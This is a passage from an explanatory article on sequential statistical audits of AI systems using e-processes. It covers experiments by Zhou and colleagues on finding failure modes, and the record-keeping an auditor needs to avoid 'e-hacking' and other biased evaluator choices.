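A pass means much less without a consistent strategy. In the version tested, rejecting the auditor's hypothesis shows only that at least one group chosen after the budget ran out met the threshold. An evaluator who kept choosing easy groups would pass almost any system, and the 5% limit would still hold.

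### Strong and weak searches in practice

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions. Zhou and colleagues simulated whether the system answered each one correctly, so they knew where its weaknesses were. The threshold was 85%. One version of the system had no failure mode, and the other three were weak in chemistry, with accuracy ranging from 25–40% in the most severe case to 60–77% in the mildest. Each audit could use up to 40 questions to find a failure mode and up to 250 in total. The team ran 100 audits in each setting.

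They tried two improvements to the basic bet. One adjusts the predicted failure rate after each result, and the other holds back part of the money in case the auditor needs time to find the weakness. In the example with the 90% standard, 20 straight passes would reduce the original dollar to $0.0066, and the evaluator would then need eight failures in a row to reach $20. If the evaluator had reserved a tenth of the dollar for bets starting at attempt 21, five failures in a row would be enough. Among the versions that let the auditor learn where to search, the one with both improvements detected failure modes best.

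Auditors that sampled evenly across subjects, or learned where to look from a separate batch of 30 questions and then stopped learning, found far fewer failure modes than those that kept learning. Auditors using these weaker strategies often passed systems that were weak in chemistry. The passes were correct in that the strategies weren't finding failure modes, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the system was sound. Zhou and colleagues connect this to the concern that poorly designed adversarial testing may be "security theater".

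An "oracle" auditor that already knew where the weakness was could detect it after as few as 15–25 questions. This is consistent with the paper's claim that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. But with these settings, an audit can only end that quickly by concluding that the system has a failure mode. A pass takes at least 59 questions, because after the budget of 40 runs out, the second series of bets needs at least 19 more questions to reach 20, even if every answer is correct.

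When the system had no failure mode, none of the methods reported one. This wasn't a hard test of the 5% limit, because the system's accuracy in chemistry was 92–96%, well above the 85% threshold. For a system right at the threshold, the limit is supported mainly by the proof.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Human reviewers had checked its output on 81 notes in 28 categories, a total of 2,268 comparisons. The output matched their judgments 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on whether a patient was a high priority. Eleven categories fell below a threshold of 83%. A single category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, too few to count as a failure mode, but the two worst categories together are large enough.

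Here too, the version with both improvements detected the problem most often and needed the fewest notes, except for an auditor that had been told which categories were weak. The learning auditor didn't know the categories' scores but came to sample weak categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. All the auditors in these experiments were programs, and Zhou and colleagues leave tests with human auditors to future work.

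### What the auditor still needs to know

With an e-process, an auditor needs to know how the evaluator planned to bet, but not when they planned to stop. In the earlier safety example, a developer claims that a model complies with less than 5% of harmful requests. An evaluator could bet against the hypothesis that the rate is 5% or more by predicting a rate of 1%. Each refusal would then multiply the e-process's value by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each harmful request the model complied with would divide it by five.

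The value would reach 20 after 73 attempts with no failures, 113 with one or 153 with two. However long the evaluator continued, a model with a true failure rate of 5% would have at most a 5% chance of passing. By contrast, the evaluator who was willing to stop at 59, 93 or 124 attempts passed such a model 9.3% of the time.

The two logs from earlier fall short of this standard. With a bet on 1%, their values are the same as their likelihood ratios, 11.4 for the log of 59 attempts and 8.9 for the log of 93. Ville's inequality adds a guarantee that, if the true rate is 5%, the value has at most an 11% chance of ever reaching 8.9, whatever stopping rule the evaluator followed.

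That guarantee applies only if whoever chose the 1% prediction did so without knowing the results, but that person doesn't have to be the evaluator. An auditor could choose a bet before opening the log or hearing the headline figure, then apply it to the recorded attempts in order. The auditor could therefore analyse an old run even if nobody can establish its stopping rule, provided that the log is complete and nobody selected it because of its results.

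A different bet would make the log of 59 attempts sufficient. An evaluator who stakes everything on a failure rate of zero reaches 20.6 after 59 refusals, but loses all the money at the first failure and can't recover. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". It is equivalent to a fixed plan of 59 attempts with no failures allowed. An evaluator who would have continued to 93 after a failure had not made that bet. The auditor therefore still needs to know what would have happened after a failure, because that depends on which bet the evaluator made.

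Choosing the bet after seeing the results can produce apparent evidence where there is none. In the log with four failures and six passes, a bet on a 70% pass rate finishes at 17.9 and a bet on 60% at 22.5. An evaluator who tries both and reports the second has exceeded the threshold by choosing the prediction that best fits the data. Ramdas and colleagues call this "e-hacking", and say it is "still humbug" to claim after the outcome that you would have bet a certain way. They suggest registering the bet in advance or giving the decisions to different people.

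An adaptive audit therefore needs a more detailed record than a fixed plan. The evaluator might set a new bet for every case, and the auditor must be able to confirm that each bet was set before its outcome. A timestamped rule for calculating the bets would be enough if the evaluator followed it exactly. If a person chose the groups by judgement, each choice needs its own entry, with a timestamp the evaluator can't alter.

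The record must also show how the evaluator drew each case from its group. Suppose a system always fails on a particular 0.5% of requests and passes all the others. Every group that makes up at least 5% of requests has a pass rate of at least 90%, so none is a failure mode under a 90% threshold. But an evaluator who picks three of the bad requests by hand will bring the value to 27 and wrongly report a failure mode. This problem is common in adversarial testing, where evaluators write prompts themselves. Zhou and colleagues accept that the conclusion then applies to the mix of cases the evaluator produced, and that a weakness found this way may be rarer than the 5% minimum.

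Outside information can restrict the evaluator's freedom to stop. If the evaluator stops because a colleague's separate test went badly, the 5% limit still holds as long as the attempts are independent, although the colleague's result may change a Bayesian's posterior. But if the colleague has already tried the same prompts and the model repeats its answers, the evaluator can foresee a bad result and stop just before it. The guarantee doesn't cover that, so the auditor should ask who had seen results for those prompts before the run.

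Finally, the auditor needs to know about every audit the evaluator started, because each one is another chance of a false alarm. Error budgets can account for this, but with e-processes the auditor can also combine successive audits of the same hypothesis by multiplying their final values. If an evaluator abandons an audit after ten passes, when its value is 0.08, and starts another that reaches 27, the combined value is only 2.2. The auditor can calculate this without knowing why the evaluator abandoned the first audit, but only if its results are still in the record.
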